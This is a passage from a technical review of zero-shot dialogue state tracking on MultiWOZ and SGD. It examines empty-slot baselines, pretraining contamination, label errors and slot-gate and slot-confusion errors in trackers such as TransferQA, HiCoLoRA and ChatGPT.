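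Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with a benefit from varied training domains but cannot isolate it. When they trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 version of HiCoLoRA on the 36-domain collection that Li, Chen and colleagues had used for FnCTOD, its hotel score rose from 42.0% to 49.2%, the highest for hotels in any of these tests on MultiWOZ 2.1. But Zhang and colleagues object that the collection includes domains that overlap with MultiWOZ's.

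### How much is knowledge of the world?

ChatGPT scored about 20 points above D3ST on hotels, which Heck and colleagues credit to its general knowledge. That knowledge may well have helped with unfamiliar slots such as parking, but something else must account for ChatGPT's 22-point lead on trains. Every train slot name also occurs in another domain, so knowledge of unfamiliar concepts should have given ChatGPT a much smaller advantage there. ChatGPT also led by almost 18 points on restaurants, but it trailed on attractions and taxis.

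Knowing what hotel parking is also isn't enough. Song and colleagues gave five models the same kind of prompt, and their hotel scores ranged from 23.2% for Llama 3.1 8B to 47.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 25.3%, far below the original ChatGPT, which was about two years older. The gap probably reflects how Gemini followed the instructions or recorded the answers, rather than weaker knowledge of hotels.

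Small amounts of training on dialogue can produce gains as large as ChatGPT's. Fine-tuning on 7,200 conversations from other datasets raised Llama 2 13B from 29.5% to 46.8% on hotels in the FnCTOD tests. TransferQA scored 22.7% without hotel data and 43.4% with 1% of it, about 34 conversations, although Lin and colleagues measured the two scores on different versions of MultiWOZ. A few dozen conversations can teach a model what MultiWOZ's annotators expect in each slot, but little about hotels that it had not already learned from general text.

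The published scores cannot separate the effect of world knowledge from the effects of model size and instruction tuning. A clearer test would compare the same model before and after instruction tuning and report separate results for parking, internet and stars.

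## Do the scores measure generalisation?

A zero-shot score should show how well a tracker handles a domain for which it has no labelled examples. The score is too high if the tracker had some other access to the domain or the test, and too low if the test counts correct answers as errors. Both problems affect MultiWOZ. A tracker can also score well above zero without understanding anything about the domain.

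### The score for leaving every slot empty

A tracker that answers "none" for every slot gets about 59% joint goal accuracy (JGA) on taxi dialogues, the same as the early scores. Campagna and colleagues found that this strategy would have matched TRADE's zero-shot JGA. When they broke down the restaurant results by number of filled slots, TRADE was right in every turn where the restaurant state was empty and wrong in every other turn.

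These figures help to estimate how often later trackers are right when there is something to track. If f is the share of turns with an empty state and J is a tracker's JGA, its accuracy on the remaining turns is at least

(J − f) / (1 − f)

The true figure is higher if the tracker wrongly fills slots in some of the empty turns. The table applies this to HiCoLoRA with its small base model and to GPT-4 with FnCTOD. All figures are percentages on MultiWOZ 2.1.

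| Domain | JGA with every slot empty | HiCoLoRA: JGA | HiCoLoRA: minimum accuracy on filled turns | GPT-4: JGA | GPT-4: minimum accuracy on filled turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 19.5 | 20.4 | 1 | 45.2 | 32 |
| Restaurant | 16.4 | 31.0 | 17 | 63.2 | 56 |
| Train | 22.9 | 44.5 | 28 | 69.5 | 60 |
| Attraction | 22.8 | 38.9 | 21 | 58.8 | 47 |
| Taxi | 59.2 | 68.9 | 24 | 76.4 | 42 |

The calculation assumes that all three teams counted the same turns, which is not certain. If they did, GPT-4's best domain is trains, and taxis drop from first place to fourth. HiCoLoRA's hotel score is less than a point above that of a tracker that leaves every slot empty. TRADE's original average of 25.6%, measured on MultiWOZ 2.0, is below the "every slot empty" column's average of 28.2%.

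TRADE could fall below that level because of how Wu and colleagues withheld a domain. They removed its labels but kept the conversations that mention it, whereas Campagna and colleagues removed both. When Campagna and colleagues ran TRADE both ways, keeping the conversations lowered JGA by two to six points in four domains and raised it by one point on taxis, while slot accuracy rose in all five. TRADE probably filled more slots after training on those conversations, getting some of them right but also getting turns wrong by filling slots that should have stayed empty.

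### Was the test in the pretraining data?

MultiWOZ dates from 2018 and SGD from 2019, so a model pretrained on web data from 2021 may have been trained on both. *WinoWhat* (2025) describes degrees of contamination, from pretraining data that discusses a benchmark to data that contains its test items with their labels. Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Task Contamination*, studied a case in between, where the pretraining data contains labelled examples of the task but not necessarily the test items. They argue that a model trained on such examples is no longer working zero-shot.

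Li and Flanigan tested 12 models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and several open models, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, the dataset came out before the model's developers collected its training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards. They checked whether each model beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. The models did so significantly more often on the older datasets. A fine-tuned model's accuracy was unrelated to a dataset's age, so the newer datasets did not seem to be harder.

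Li and Flanigan also asked the models to write out training examples for each task. GPT-3.5 Turbo could do this for all nine datasets from before 2021. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was newer than the model's training data and the model could not produce examples. The model beat the majority baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the 51.

This is good evidence that contamination raised some early zero-shot scores, but weaker evidence that the models could not handle new tasks. The open models stayed close to the majority baseline even on old datasets, so their failures on new ones show little. The newest models in the study date from March 2023, and the result does not carry over to later ones. Li and Flanigan could not determine how many points contamination added. On Spider, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, models that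 reproduced more of the dataset word for word also scored higher (correlation 0.88), but better models may simply be better at both reproducing the data and writing the queries.

None of these datasets involves dialogue state tracking. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) reports that ChatGPT could reproduce the opening lines of CoNLL-2003, a labelled news dataset that people had uploaded to GitHub several times. SGD is also on GitHub, so models may have seen it in training too. Language models can memorise dialogue states, since Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, recovered thousands of them from models fine-tuned on such data.

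The most direct evidence on MultiWOZ is reassuring, though it concerns only one model. King and Flanigan (2024), in *Unsupervised End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialogue with LLMs*, searched the pretraining data of StarCoder, an open model for writing code, and found less than 0.06% of MultiWOZ's labelled turns. OpenAI has not released the training data for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so outsiders cannot search it. A search can also miss reworded copies, and *WinoWhat* cites earlier work showing that researchers can underestimate the effect of even slight contamination. King and Flanigan tested only MultiWOZ, so their results leave the question open for SGD.

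GPT-4 with FnCTOD got the full MultiWOZ dialogue state right in only 38.7% of turns, so it was not reciting the test labels from memory. It could still have learned the slot names or the annotators' habits from its pretraining data.

### Related domains in the training data

Researchers know much more about their fine-tuning data, but they disagree about what it can contain if a test is to count as zero-shot. Zhang and colleagues, who built HiCoLoRA, say that the fine-tuned version of FnCTOD breaks the zero-shot condition because some of its 36 training domains overlap with MultiWOZ's. SGD, one of the five sources of FnCTOD's training data, includes hotel and restaurant services. Li, Chen and colleagues, who built FnCTOD, consider their own test harder. They left out MultiWOZ entirely, whereas HiCoLoRA trains on four of MultiWOZ's five domains and can learn how its annotators work.

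Training the Llama 2 version of HiCoLoRA on FnCTOD's data raised its average from 60.0% to 63.1%. It gained seven points on hotels, 5.3 on trains and 2.9 on restaurants, but less than one each on attractions and taxis. Similar domains in the new data may explain the gains, but so may the larger number of domains, which rose from four to 36.

Experiments that remove only the similar domains give a better estimate of the effect of overlap. Scores fell by three to six points for HiCoLoRA on transport and for Finch and Choi's Llama 2 with SGD, but did not fall for Llama 2 with their much larger synthetic dataset. Overlap seems to add a few points, which matters when two methods are two points apart but cannot explain GPT-4's 20-point lead over a small fine-tuned tracker.

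HiCoLoRA has a similar problem because its base model was trained on dialogue. That training may add one to three points to its score, since T5DST scores that much higher on the same base than on plain T5-small.

### What "zero-shot" allows

The word "shot" has two meanings in this field. Li, Chen and colleagues explain that in prompting it refers to the number of examples in the prompt, while in dialogue state tracking it refers to the number of target-domain examples in the training data. Their open models were zero-shot in the second sense, although the prompt included five example conversations.

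Campagna and colleagues use the term even more loosely. They generate synthetic conversations with a program that starts from a general outline of how people make bookings, with 34 possible steps. In one step, for example, the assistant proposes a place and the user adds a condition. The program uses templates to turn these steps into sentences, then fills in the target domain's slots and values. Each new domain needs fewer than 100 templates of its own, which the team based on real validation conversations from that domain. The program also adapts sentences from similar domains, so a request for a restaurant in the city centre becomes a request for a hotel there.

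Adding the synthetic conversations raised the average score of SUMBT, a 2019 tracker built on Google's BERT language model, from 28.2% to 48.7%. Its score rose from 22.6% to 52.8% on attractions, but only from 59.5% to 62.6% on taxis. The new average is well above the 40.8% that HiCoLoRA reached in 2025 without synthetic target-domain data, although HiCoLoRA's model is only about half the size. A list of the target domain's values and some knowledge of how people talk about them can therefore raise scores more than several years of improved methods.

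Including a single example in the prompt departs less from the zero-shot setting. *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2022) introduced IC-DST, which gives Codex, an OpenAI model for code, the schema as database tables. To add a domain, a developer updates the tables and writes a demonstration. With this setup, IC-DST reached 35.3% accuracy over the full state on MultiWOZ 2.4, compared with 48.4% when it could draw on about 80 labelled conversations. These scores do not measure how much the demonstration contributed.

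Li, Chen and colleagues say that IC-DST is not strictly zero-shot because it needs in-domain data to train the component that selects examples. Their objection seems to apply only to the version with 80 conversations, since the zero-shot version requires no training. King and Flanigan object more narrowly that an expert still has to annotate an example to show the model the format.

They propose a different rule, under which a system may use the schema and unlabelled conversations from the target domain, but no annotations. A company whose staff already take bookings by phone or chat would have such conversations. StarCoder first predicts the labels, then a smaller version of the model trains on those predictions and labels the conversations again, and the final system trains on the new labels. That system met all of the user's goals in 68.3% of MultiWOZ conversations, while GPT-3.5, using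 the schema alone, did so in 26.7%.

GPT-3.5 scored 31.2% in an earlier test, where the assistant's previous replies contained placeholders from the human annotations, such as "[hotel_name]", instead of actual values. Removing this hidden help accounts for the 4.5-point drop.

The main settings that researchers have called zero-shot, or that come close to it, differ as follows:

| Setting | Labelled tracking data used in training | What the system receives from the target domain |
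|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | the other four MultiWOZ domains | slot names; conversations with the domain's labels removed |
| Zhang and colleagues | the other four MultiWOZ domains | slot questions |
| Campagna and colleagues | the other four domains, plus synthetic target conversations | all slots and values; templates based on real conversations |
| Li, Chen and colleagues, fine-tuned model | 36 domains from other datasets, some of them similar | schema |
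| Li, Chen and colleagues, other open models | none added | schema; five example conversations |
| Lin and colleagues, TransferQA | none | slot questions; permitted values |
| Heck and colleagues | none added | slot descriptions; some permitted values |
| *In-Context Learning for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking* | none added | schema; a demonstration |
| King and Flanigan | none added | schema; unlabelled conversations |

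"None added" means the researchers supplied no such data, although the model's pretraining data may have included some. Even providing a schema can be controversial. Zhang and colleagues count FnCTOD's detailed descriptions as a departure from minimal prompting, but SGD's designers intended trackers to rely on such descriptions.

### When the label is wrong

The problems so far have mostly inflated scores. Mistakes in the labels lower them, because a tracker that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Li and colleagues reviewed 300 zero-shot errors by their GPT-2 tracker and attributed 30% of them to wrong or inconsistent labels.

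The typical inconsistency concerns preferences that the user accepted but did not bring up. Suppose the assistant offers a guesthouse with free internet and the user replies, "Great, book it." One annotator records only the name of the guesthouse. Another also fills in the slots for type and internet, reasoning that the user agreed to both. Both readings are defensible, but a tracker can match only one. In 10% of the reviewed errors, the annotator had left out a preference of this kind, and in another 5% the annotator had recorded one. Such preferences are common, as Li and colleagues count about a tenth of all slot values as coming from the user's reaction to a suggestion.

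A question can cause the same problem. In a conversation that Li and colleagues reproduce, the user asks whether a guesthouse has internet, learns that it does, and says thanks. The internet slot is labelled "yes", so the tracker is marked wrong for leaving it empty. Campagna and colleagues list other causes, including annotators who enter a value a turn late.

Li and colleagues reviewed 20 errors of each of three types in each domain, so rare types count as much as common ones in the 30% figure, and it is not the share of label errors among all mistakes. Correcting the labels also would not make 30% of the wrong turns right, because a turn with one bad label often contains a real mistake too.

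MultiWOZ 2.4, which has corrected test labels, gives a better idea of the effect on scores. The fairest comparison is between results for the same system on versions 2.1 and 2.4. Pyun, Park and Jo (2025), in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples*, provide several. Their own method, CombiSearch, chooses labelled conversations to put in GPT-3.5's prompt, as does RefPyDST, an earlier system that they reran. DS2 is a fine-tuned T5-large. All three use labelled data from every domain, so only the first row below is zero-shot:

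| System | Labelled MultiWOZ data | JGA on 2.1 (%) | JGA on 2.4 (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finch and Choi's Llama 2, average per domain | the other four domains | 56.2 | 65.9 | 9.7 |
| DS2 | all domains | 53.3 | 57.9 | 4.6 |
| RefPyDST | all domains | 48.9 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| CombiSearch | all domains | 50.0 | 64.2 | 14.2 |
| D3ST | all domains | 57.8 | 75.9 | 18.1 |

Bad labels also hide differences between trackers. CombiSearch leads RefPyDST by 1.1 points on version 2.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.4. Correcting a label raises a tracker's score only if the tracker got the rest of the state right, so accurate trackers tend to gain more. Corrections can also change the ranking: DS2 is ahead of CombiSearch on version 2.1 but behind it on version 2.4. Perhaps DS2 learned during fine-tuning to reproduce the annotators' mistakes, which counted as correct on version 2.1, but D3ST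 is also fine-tuned and gained the most.

Finch and Choi's zero-shot model gained the most on hotels (12.6 points) and the least on taxis (5.9). Some of the hotel domain's apparent difficulty may therefore come from its labels, since assistants tend to mention optional features such as internet and parking without being asked.

Noisy labels may also harm training. King and Flanigan's system had a success rate of 61.7% when trained on MultiWOZ's human annotations, compared with 68.3% when trained on labels it had inferred. Success rate, unlike JGA, is measured over whole conversations, but the result would be odd if the human labels were reliable.

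### One value, two spellings

A tracker can also lose points for a correct answer that is worded differently from the label. If the label for the visitor's taxi destination is "Playhouse" and the tracker outputs "the Playhouse", an exact comparison marks turns 3 and 4 of her conversation wrong. JGA drops from 100% to 50%, although the taxi would go to the right place.

Normalisation prevents this by converting both values to a standard form before comparing them. A program might put everything in lower case, remove "the", and turn "6:45 pm" into "18:45". It also needs a list of equivalent spellings. FnCTOD's function calls use "centre" for the middle of town, while a prompt that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from LDST offers "center". Without that list, a model that copies one spelling from its prompt will be marked wrong whenever the label uses the other.

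Exact-match scoring probably penalises general-purpose models most. Unlike a model working only from a prompt, a tracker trained on four MultiWOZ domains has learned how times and names are written in the dataset. Part of the advantage of in-domain training may therefore be knowledge of these conventions, which a few lines of code could supply.

Normalisation can also make scoring too lenient. "18:45" and "18:15" differ by one character, so a program that accepts near matches could pass a taxi booked for the wrong time. Safa and Şahin's pipeline accepts near matches, but its prompts also differ from those of other systems, so comparing their scores cannot show how many points near matching adds. Scoring the same predictions with and without near matching would show this.

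### What a clean test would need

The safest material would be conversations about a service that did not exist when the model's developers collected their data. A late release date is not enough on its own. Li and Flanigan describe a financial dataset released after GPT-3's training cut-off, yet later versions of GPT-3 did notably well on it. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 on it before publishing, and OpenAI may have used those queries to update its models. Testers would therefore have to keep the labels private. *WinoWhat* reports that the creators of WinoGrande, a reasoning benchmark, did this.

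MultiWOZ could still help detect memorisation. Where version 2.4 corrects a label from 2.1, a model working from the conversation should usually give the corrected value. If a model with no MultiWOZ training often gives the old, mistaken value, and nothing in the conversation supports it, the model has probably seen the old labels.

Researchers would also have to list everything the system received from the target domain, including any conversations they read while writing the prompt. For a fine-tuned tracker, they could train one version with related domains and one without, as Finch and Choi did, and report both scores.

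The annotators would need a written rule for accepted offers before they started. If two of them labelled each conversation independently, their rate of agreement would indicate how high a tracker could reasonably score. The testers would publish the normalisation program with the data. They would also report the score a tracker would get by leaving every slot empty, and each tracker's accuracy on turns where at least one slot has a value.

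## Can the model tell which slots the user has filled?

For every slot, a tracker must decide whether the user has filled it and, if so, with what value. In held-out domains, the first decision, called the slot gate, has often caused more errors than the choice of value.

### Three kinds of error

By the end of her conversation, the visitor has asked for parking and moved her taxi to 19:00. She has not asked for internet. Suppose a tracker gets these three slots wrong:

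| Slot | Correct | Predicted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| hotel: internet | none | yes | spurious value |
| hotel: parking | yes | none | ignored slot |
| taxi: leave at | 19:00 | 18:45 | wrong value |

A spurious value is one the tracker gives to a slot that should be empty. An ignored slot is one the user has filled but the tracker leaves empty. Both are mistakes at the slot gate. With a wrong value, the tracker correctly marks the slot as filled but enters the wrong value.

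Lin and colleagues sorted TransferQA's zero-shot errors on MultiWOZ 2.1 into three types. Ignored slots made up 42.25% and spurious values 37.54%, so 79.79% of the errors came from the slot gate. Wrong values made up the other 20.21%.

The paper gives a typical example of each gate error. In the first, the user asks for a restaurant by name, the Maharajah Tandoori. The assistant replies that it serves Indian food, is in the west and is expensive, and the user books a table. TransferQA records the name and booking details correctly, but it also fills in the food, area and price range, which the labels leave empty. The question for the price range slot was "what is the price range of the restaurant that the user is interested in?" "Expensive" is literally the right answer, but the user never asked for an expensive restaurant, just as the user never asked for Linden House's free internet.

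In the second conversation, the user asks for a cheap place to stay in the east of town, and TransferQA leaves the area and price range empty. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the user not explicitly mentioning a hotel. They suggest that better questions might help, but the price question already included "hotel or guesthouse", so adding one synonym was not enough.

One misreading can also cause two kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who named a restaurant, Pizza Hut Fen Ditton. HiCoLoRA split the name, recording "pizza hut" as the type of food, which is a spurious value, and "fen ditton" as the restaurant, which is a wrong value.

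### What would a perfect gate fix?

With the perfect gate that Lin and colleagues gave TransferQA, average joint goal accuracy (JGA) rose from 35.8% to 56.1% on MultiWOZ and from 20.7% to 48.0% on SGD. The MultiWOZ gains varied greatly by domain:

| Held-out domain | JGA, own gate (%) | JGA, perfect gate (%) | Estimated accuracy on filled turns, perfect gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 22.7 | 53.9 | 43 |
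| Restaurant | 26.3 | 56.8 | 48 |
| Attraction | 31.3 | 56.8 | 44 |
| Train | 36.7 | 49.6 | 35 |
| Taxi | 61.9 | 63.2 | 10 |

The last column excludes empty turns. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for HiCoLoRA and GPT-4, and again relies on the assumption that the teams counted the same turns.

The perfect gate hardly improved results for taxis, even though it removed every spurious value and every ignored slot. TransferQA's main problem with taxis was therefore finding the right values. Even when given exactly which taxi slots were filled, it got the whole taxi state right in only about one in ten filled turns. Better gating would do little for this domain because so many of its values have to come from other slots.

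Wrong values are also a bigger problem than their 20% share of errors suggests. With a perfect gate, an average of 44% of turns still contained at least one wrong value. A tracker that ignores a slot never chooses a value for it, so any failure to find the right value shows up only once the gate is fixed.

With the perfect gate, average goal accuracy on SGD rose from 62.2% to 76.6%. This metric does not count spurious values, so the improvement must have come from slots that TransferQA had previously missed.

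### Why times and yes/no slots fail differently

Li and colleagues broke down the zero-shot errors of their larger GPT-2 tracker by type of slot. The figures are percentages of the errors within each type, and wrong values are the remainder after the other two:

| Error | Categorical | Open | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored slot | 76.8 | 65.3 | 53.5 | 19.9 |
| Spurious value | 16.0 | 8.4 | 22.3 | 47.7 |
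| Wrong value | 7.2 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 32.4 |

Times have a distinctive format, so a tracker that has learned to recognise times such as "18:45" in train bookings can also recognise them in taxi requests, and it rarely overlooks one. Deciding which slot a time belongs to is harder, because "leave at" and "arrive by" are closely related and accept the same values. If the tracker enters 18:45 in both slots, one of the entries is spurious. This probably explains much of the 47.7%.

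Values of the other slot types often look like ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues point out that people also use the same phrases without setting a requirement, so real requirements are easy to miss. Yes/no slots are an extreme case, since a user who wants parking will seldom say "yes". Wrong values are rare among errors on categorical slots, perhaps because these slots have only a few possible values.

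These are shares of errors, not error rates, so the table does not show that the tracker handled times better overall. The table also depends on the labels, and the label is debatable in Li and colleagues' example of an ignored slot, the internet slot in the guesthouse conversation.

Their example of a spurious value is clearer. The user wants a boat attraction in the west, and the assistant suggests the Cambridge Punter in the centre. The user agrees that this is too far and asks about museums instead, but the tracker records the Cambridge Punter as the attraction's name.

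Both examples involve information the assistant supplied. According to Li and colleagues, users state 79.5% of slot values explicitly. Another 9.7% come from users' reactions to the assistant's suggestions, and 10.8% are implicit, meaning the value does not appear word for word in the conversation. However, the tracker's errors were spread evenly across these three sources. If that means a third each, the tracker was seven or eight times as likely to make an error on a suggested or implicit value as on an explicit one.

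### "No preference" and slots that do not exist

Prompted models made different gate errors. Heck and colleagues found that ChatGPT, in January 2023, used "dontcare" far too often. It recognised more cases of real indifference than the supervised tracker TripPy, but it also reported indifference where the user had expressed none. About 35% of the slots it filled that should have been empty contained "dontcare", compared with 5% for TripPy.

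In one conversation, a user asked for a taxi from a Pizza Hut after 04:30, and ChatGPT recorded that the user did not mind which hotel or what type of attraction. In another, a user declined the offer of a restaurant table, and ChatGPT entered "dontcare" for the number of people, the day and the time. A third user asked for a train to Cambridge on Tuesday without mentioning a time, and ChatGPT recorded "dontcare" for both the departure and arrival times.

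If the departure time is "none", the assistant still has to ask for it, but if the value is "dontcare", it may book any train that day.

Heck and colleagues suspect that the wording of their prompt caused this behaviour. Pyun and colleagues saw similar behaviour in 2025 with a different prompt and model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. When the prompt contained three example conversations, the model began by marking every slot in the domain as "dontcare" and filled in the real values later. It did not do this with ten examples. The prompt used for ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. A model may need to see several examples before it distinguishes "not mentioned" from "no preference".

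ChatGPT also filled slots that were not in its prompt. Heck and colleagues sorted its slot predictions as follows:

| Predicted slot | Share of predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| A slot listed in the prompt | 90.4 |
| Information that the user can request, such as a postcode | 8.6 |
| A listed slot under another name | 0.3 |
| A made-up slot | 0.6 |

Most of the unlisted slots were a side effect of the instructions, which required ChatGPT to put a question mark in any slot whose value the user was asking for. When a user asked for a hotel's address and postcode, ChatGPT created a slot for each and filled it in once the assistant had answered. MultiWOZ's standard evaluation does not score such slots, so they did not lower ChatGPT's JGA. Heck and colleagues see them as useful, because a model that detects unlisted information could help developers extend a schema.

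ChatGPT also missed filled slots, failing to record about 28% of the values that the assistant had proposed and the user had accepted. In one case, the assistant recommended the Autumn House, the user replied "Yes please" and gave the booking details, and ChatGPT left the hotel's name empty. Yet when another user said "That sounds perfect!" about a restaurant called Prezzo, ChatGPT recorded its name, area, food and price range. The prompt did not explain what to do with accepted suggestions, and ChatGPT handled them inconsistently.

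### Seven types of error in prompted models

Pyun and colleagues built a tool that sorts errors more finely. It first separates misses, where something in the correct state is absent from the prediction, from hallucinations, where the prediction contains something that the correct state does not. It then divides these into seven types. The examples here use the Linden House conversation, with some changes:

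| Type | What the tracker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss-total | Leaves out a slot and its value | Parking is missing |
| Miss-dontcare | Fails to record that the user has no preference | The visitor says any number of stars will do, but the slot stays empty |
| Miss-delete | Fails to remove a requirement that the user has dropped | The visitor no longer needs parking, but "yes" remains |
| Miss-confuse | Misses a slot by confusing it with another | 18:45 goes into "arrive by", leaving "leave at" empty |
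| Hallucination-total | Adds a slot and value that the conversation does not support | Internet is "yes" |
| Hallucination-value | Fills the right slot with a value that does not match the conversation | The booking is for Saturday instead of Friday |
| Hallucination-overwrite | Wrongly changes a value that it had already recorded | The price range changes from cheap to moderate without a request |

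The tool also records whether each error arose in the current turn or carried over from an earlier one. Its categories do not correspond exactly to the three simpler ones. Miss-delete, for instance, counts as a miss because the tracker failed to act on an instruction, but it leaves a value in a slot that should now be empty.

The team applied the tool to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and RefPyDST, an earlier method that they ran on the smaller Llama. They tested each system first without examples and then with ten labelled conversations in the prompt. Hallucinations were generally more common than misses without examples, but with ten examples, misses outnumbered hallucinations for every system except GPT-3.5.

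Miss-total and hallucination-total were the most frequent error types throughout, apart from formatting errors in RefPyDST, which writes its output as Python code. Like TransferQA, these models therefore had basic trouble deciding whether a slot was filled. Missed slots were often names, because the models failed to detect that the user had confirmed a suggestion or was flexible. Hallucinated slots were often areas. The models picked up details from the assistant's descriptions, misinterpreted references to earlier turns, or treated a user's question as a requirement.

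The examples probably changed the balance by showing the models what annotators leave out. A labelled conversation shows this convention when the assistant describes a restaurant but most of the restaurant's slots stay empty. Pyun and colleagues picked the ten examples at random for all systems except RefPyDST, so the examples do not seem to need to match the new conversation closely to convey this. But they came from MultiWOZ's training data, which a developer adding a new domain would not have.

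### Information that the model has but does not use

Dokme and Heck trained a linear classifier to predict which slots the user had filled, based on each model's internal state just before it wrote a database query. Their controller uses the classifier's output to repair these queries. On MultiWOZ, the classifier's F1 score ranged from 75% to 81% across the eight models. Because the classifier learned from MultiWOZ labels, some of this accuracy may reflect the annotators' conventions rather than the model's own representation of the dialogue.

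They then looked at 687 slots that Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, had left out of its queries. For each one, they checked whether the classifier detected the slot and whether the model, when given the slot's name, considered the correct value more likely than the alternatives. They also added the missing slot's name to the query and let the model write the value itself:

| Diagnosis | Omitted slots | Correct after adding the slot's name (%) |
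|---|---|---|
| Classifier does not detect the slot | 230 | 47.8 |
| Slot detected, but model favours a wrong value | 38 | 13.2 |
| Slot detected, and model does not favour a wrong value | 197 | 93.4 |
| Unclear | 222 | 55.4 |

Adding the name shows that the slot is filled without revealing the value, so it is a small-scale version of Lin and colleagues' perfect gate. It corrected about 61% of Qwen's omissions but helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 much less. Even in Llama's most favourable group, where the slot was detected and the model did not favour a wrong value, it corrected only 48.6% of omissions.

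Feng and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about one slot at a time. This also shows the model each slot's name, which may be why it returned "none" less often for filled slots. But a developer doesn't know in advance which slots are missing, and asking about all of them risks the extra spurious values that Zhao and colleagues warned of.

### Remedies that need no in-domain data

Lin and colleagues measured how TransferQA's artificial unanswerable questions affected both gate accuracy and JGA:

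| Held-out domain | Gate accuracy without them (%) | Gate accuracy with them (%) | JGA without them (%) | JGA with them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 74.8 | 77.8 | 16.2 | 22.7 |
| Restaurant | 80.0 | 81.7 | 23.0 | 26.3 |
| Attraction | 69.3 | 60.6 | 24.7 | 31.3 |
| Train | 83.5 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 36.7 |
| Taxi | 78.9 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 61.9 |

Taxis gained the most, which makes sense because about 72% of taxi slots should be empty, the highest share of any domain. On attractions, gate accuracy fell by nine points while JGA rose by almost seven. TransferQA probably answered "none" more often there, which made it right in more of the turns where all three attraction slots were empty. It would also have missed more filled slots, but many of those mistakes may have been in turns that were already wrong, so they would not have lowered JGA.

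The artificial questions also don't solve the Maharajah problem, because the assistant's description of the restaurant does contain an answer. To solve it, the model would need examples in which the text states a fact but the user has not made it a requirement.

*Prompter*, with its prefixes made from slot descriptions, mainly reduces spurious values. Aksu, Kan and Chen compared it with T5DST, using one rate for missed slots and another for spurious values:

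| Held-out domain | Missed: T5DST (%) | Missed: Prompter (%) | Spurious: T5DST (%) | Spurious: Prompter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 59.5 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 21.7 |
| Restaurant | 36.0 | 29.1 | 14.3 | 13.4 |
| Attraction | 76.6 | 69.8 | 13.8 | 11.2 |
| Train | 3.9 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 9.1 |
| Taxi | 53.6 | 54.4 | 11.0 | 8.9 |

The direction of each change is more reliable than the absolute figures. On hotels, T5DST's overall gate error was 23.7%, lower than both of its separate rates, which would be impossible if those rates were simply the shares of filled and empty slots that the model got wrong.

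Spurious values fell in every domain, but missed slots rose on hotels, trains and taxis. JGA rose from 35.3% to 39.0% on trains, where the drop in spurious values outweighed the extra missed slots, but fell from 20.0% to 19.2% on hotels. The hotel domain's unusual slots also led to some strange output. When a user asked for somewhere cheap to stay, *Prompter* recorded "cheap" for the price range, hotel type and internet slots. Software could reject "cheap" as a value for a yes/no slot, but it could not detect a spurious "yes".

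The same trade-off appears even in trackers with in-domain training. *AVERT* (2026) corrects the output of a tracker for spoken conversations, partly by adding slots that the tracker left out. The corrected output included 91.2% of the filled slots, up from 89.7%, but the share of predicted slots that the user had actually filled fell from 94.5% to 93.8%.

More varied training can also help. When Li and colleagues added SGD conversations to their training data, spurious predictions fell by 29% on average.

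For prompted models, choosing the domain first, as Li, Chen and colleagues do in FnCTOD, removes many opportunities for error. A model that has selected the taxi function has no hotel slot to mark as "dontcare". A model that has selected the hotel function can still wrongly add internet to a booking, because that slot belongs to the selected domain. If the model selects the wrong domain, it may miss every slot the user has just filled.

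A schema can also help after the model has answered. Dokme and Heck took the models' queries and deleted every slot that the relevant domain's search did not accept. This raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 44.5%. Some of the deleted slots were not inventions. A restaurant search accepts only food, price range, area and name, so the filter would delete the number of people even when the user had given it. The filter also cannot restore a missing slot or remove a spurious value from a permitted one.

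In another test, the models wrote out the complete state, using a list of permitted slots but no examples, and software then turned it into a query. The share of exactly correct queries rose slightly, to 35.3%. The extra step corrected 21% of the queries that would have been wrong, but introduced errors into half of those that would have been right.

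## Which slots and values does it mix up?

Slot confusion occurs when a tracker puts a value that belongs to one slot in another. For example, it may correctly detect that a visitor has given a time for her taxi, but put her 18:45 departure in "arrive by" instead of "leave at". "Arrive by" then has a spurious value, and if "leave at" stays empty, it counts as an ignored slot. If the visitor gives both times and the tracker swaps them, both slots have wrong values. Because slot confusion can be counted as any of these three errors, their totals don't show how often it happens.

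Li and colleagues read 300 zero-shot errors by their larger GPT-2 tracker one by one and found that in 36% of them, the tracker had given a slot another slot's value. In the same review, they blamed 30% of the errors on the labels.

The share in ordinary use would differ from that 36%, because the sample contained equal numbers of spurious values, ignored slots and wrong values. An ignored slot contains no value, so strictly it cannot contain another slot's value. If the reviewers counted no ignored slots as confusion, all 108 or so cases of confusion are among the 200 spurious or wrong values, and make up 54% of them. If, for example, 60% of the tracker's errors in ordinary use were ignored slots, confusion would account for 54% of the remaining 40%, or about 22% of all errors.

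### Slots of the same type in one domain

Whether the misplaced value came from the same domain or another one depended on which domain was held out. The middle column below follows from MultiWOZ's slot lists, and the last column gives what Li and colleagues found:

| Held-out domain | Slots of the same type within it | Usual source of the misplaced value |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | two times, two places | the same domain (over 75%) |
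| Hotel | three numbers, two yes/no slots | the same domain (over 75%) |
| Train | two times, two places | another domain |
| Restaurant | none | another domain |
| Attraction | none | another domain |

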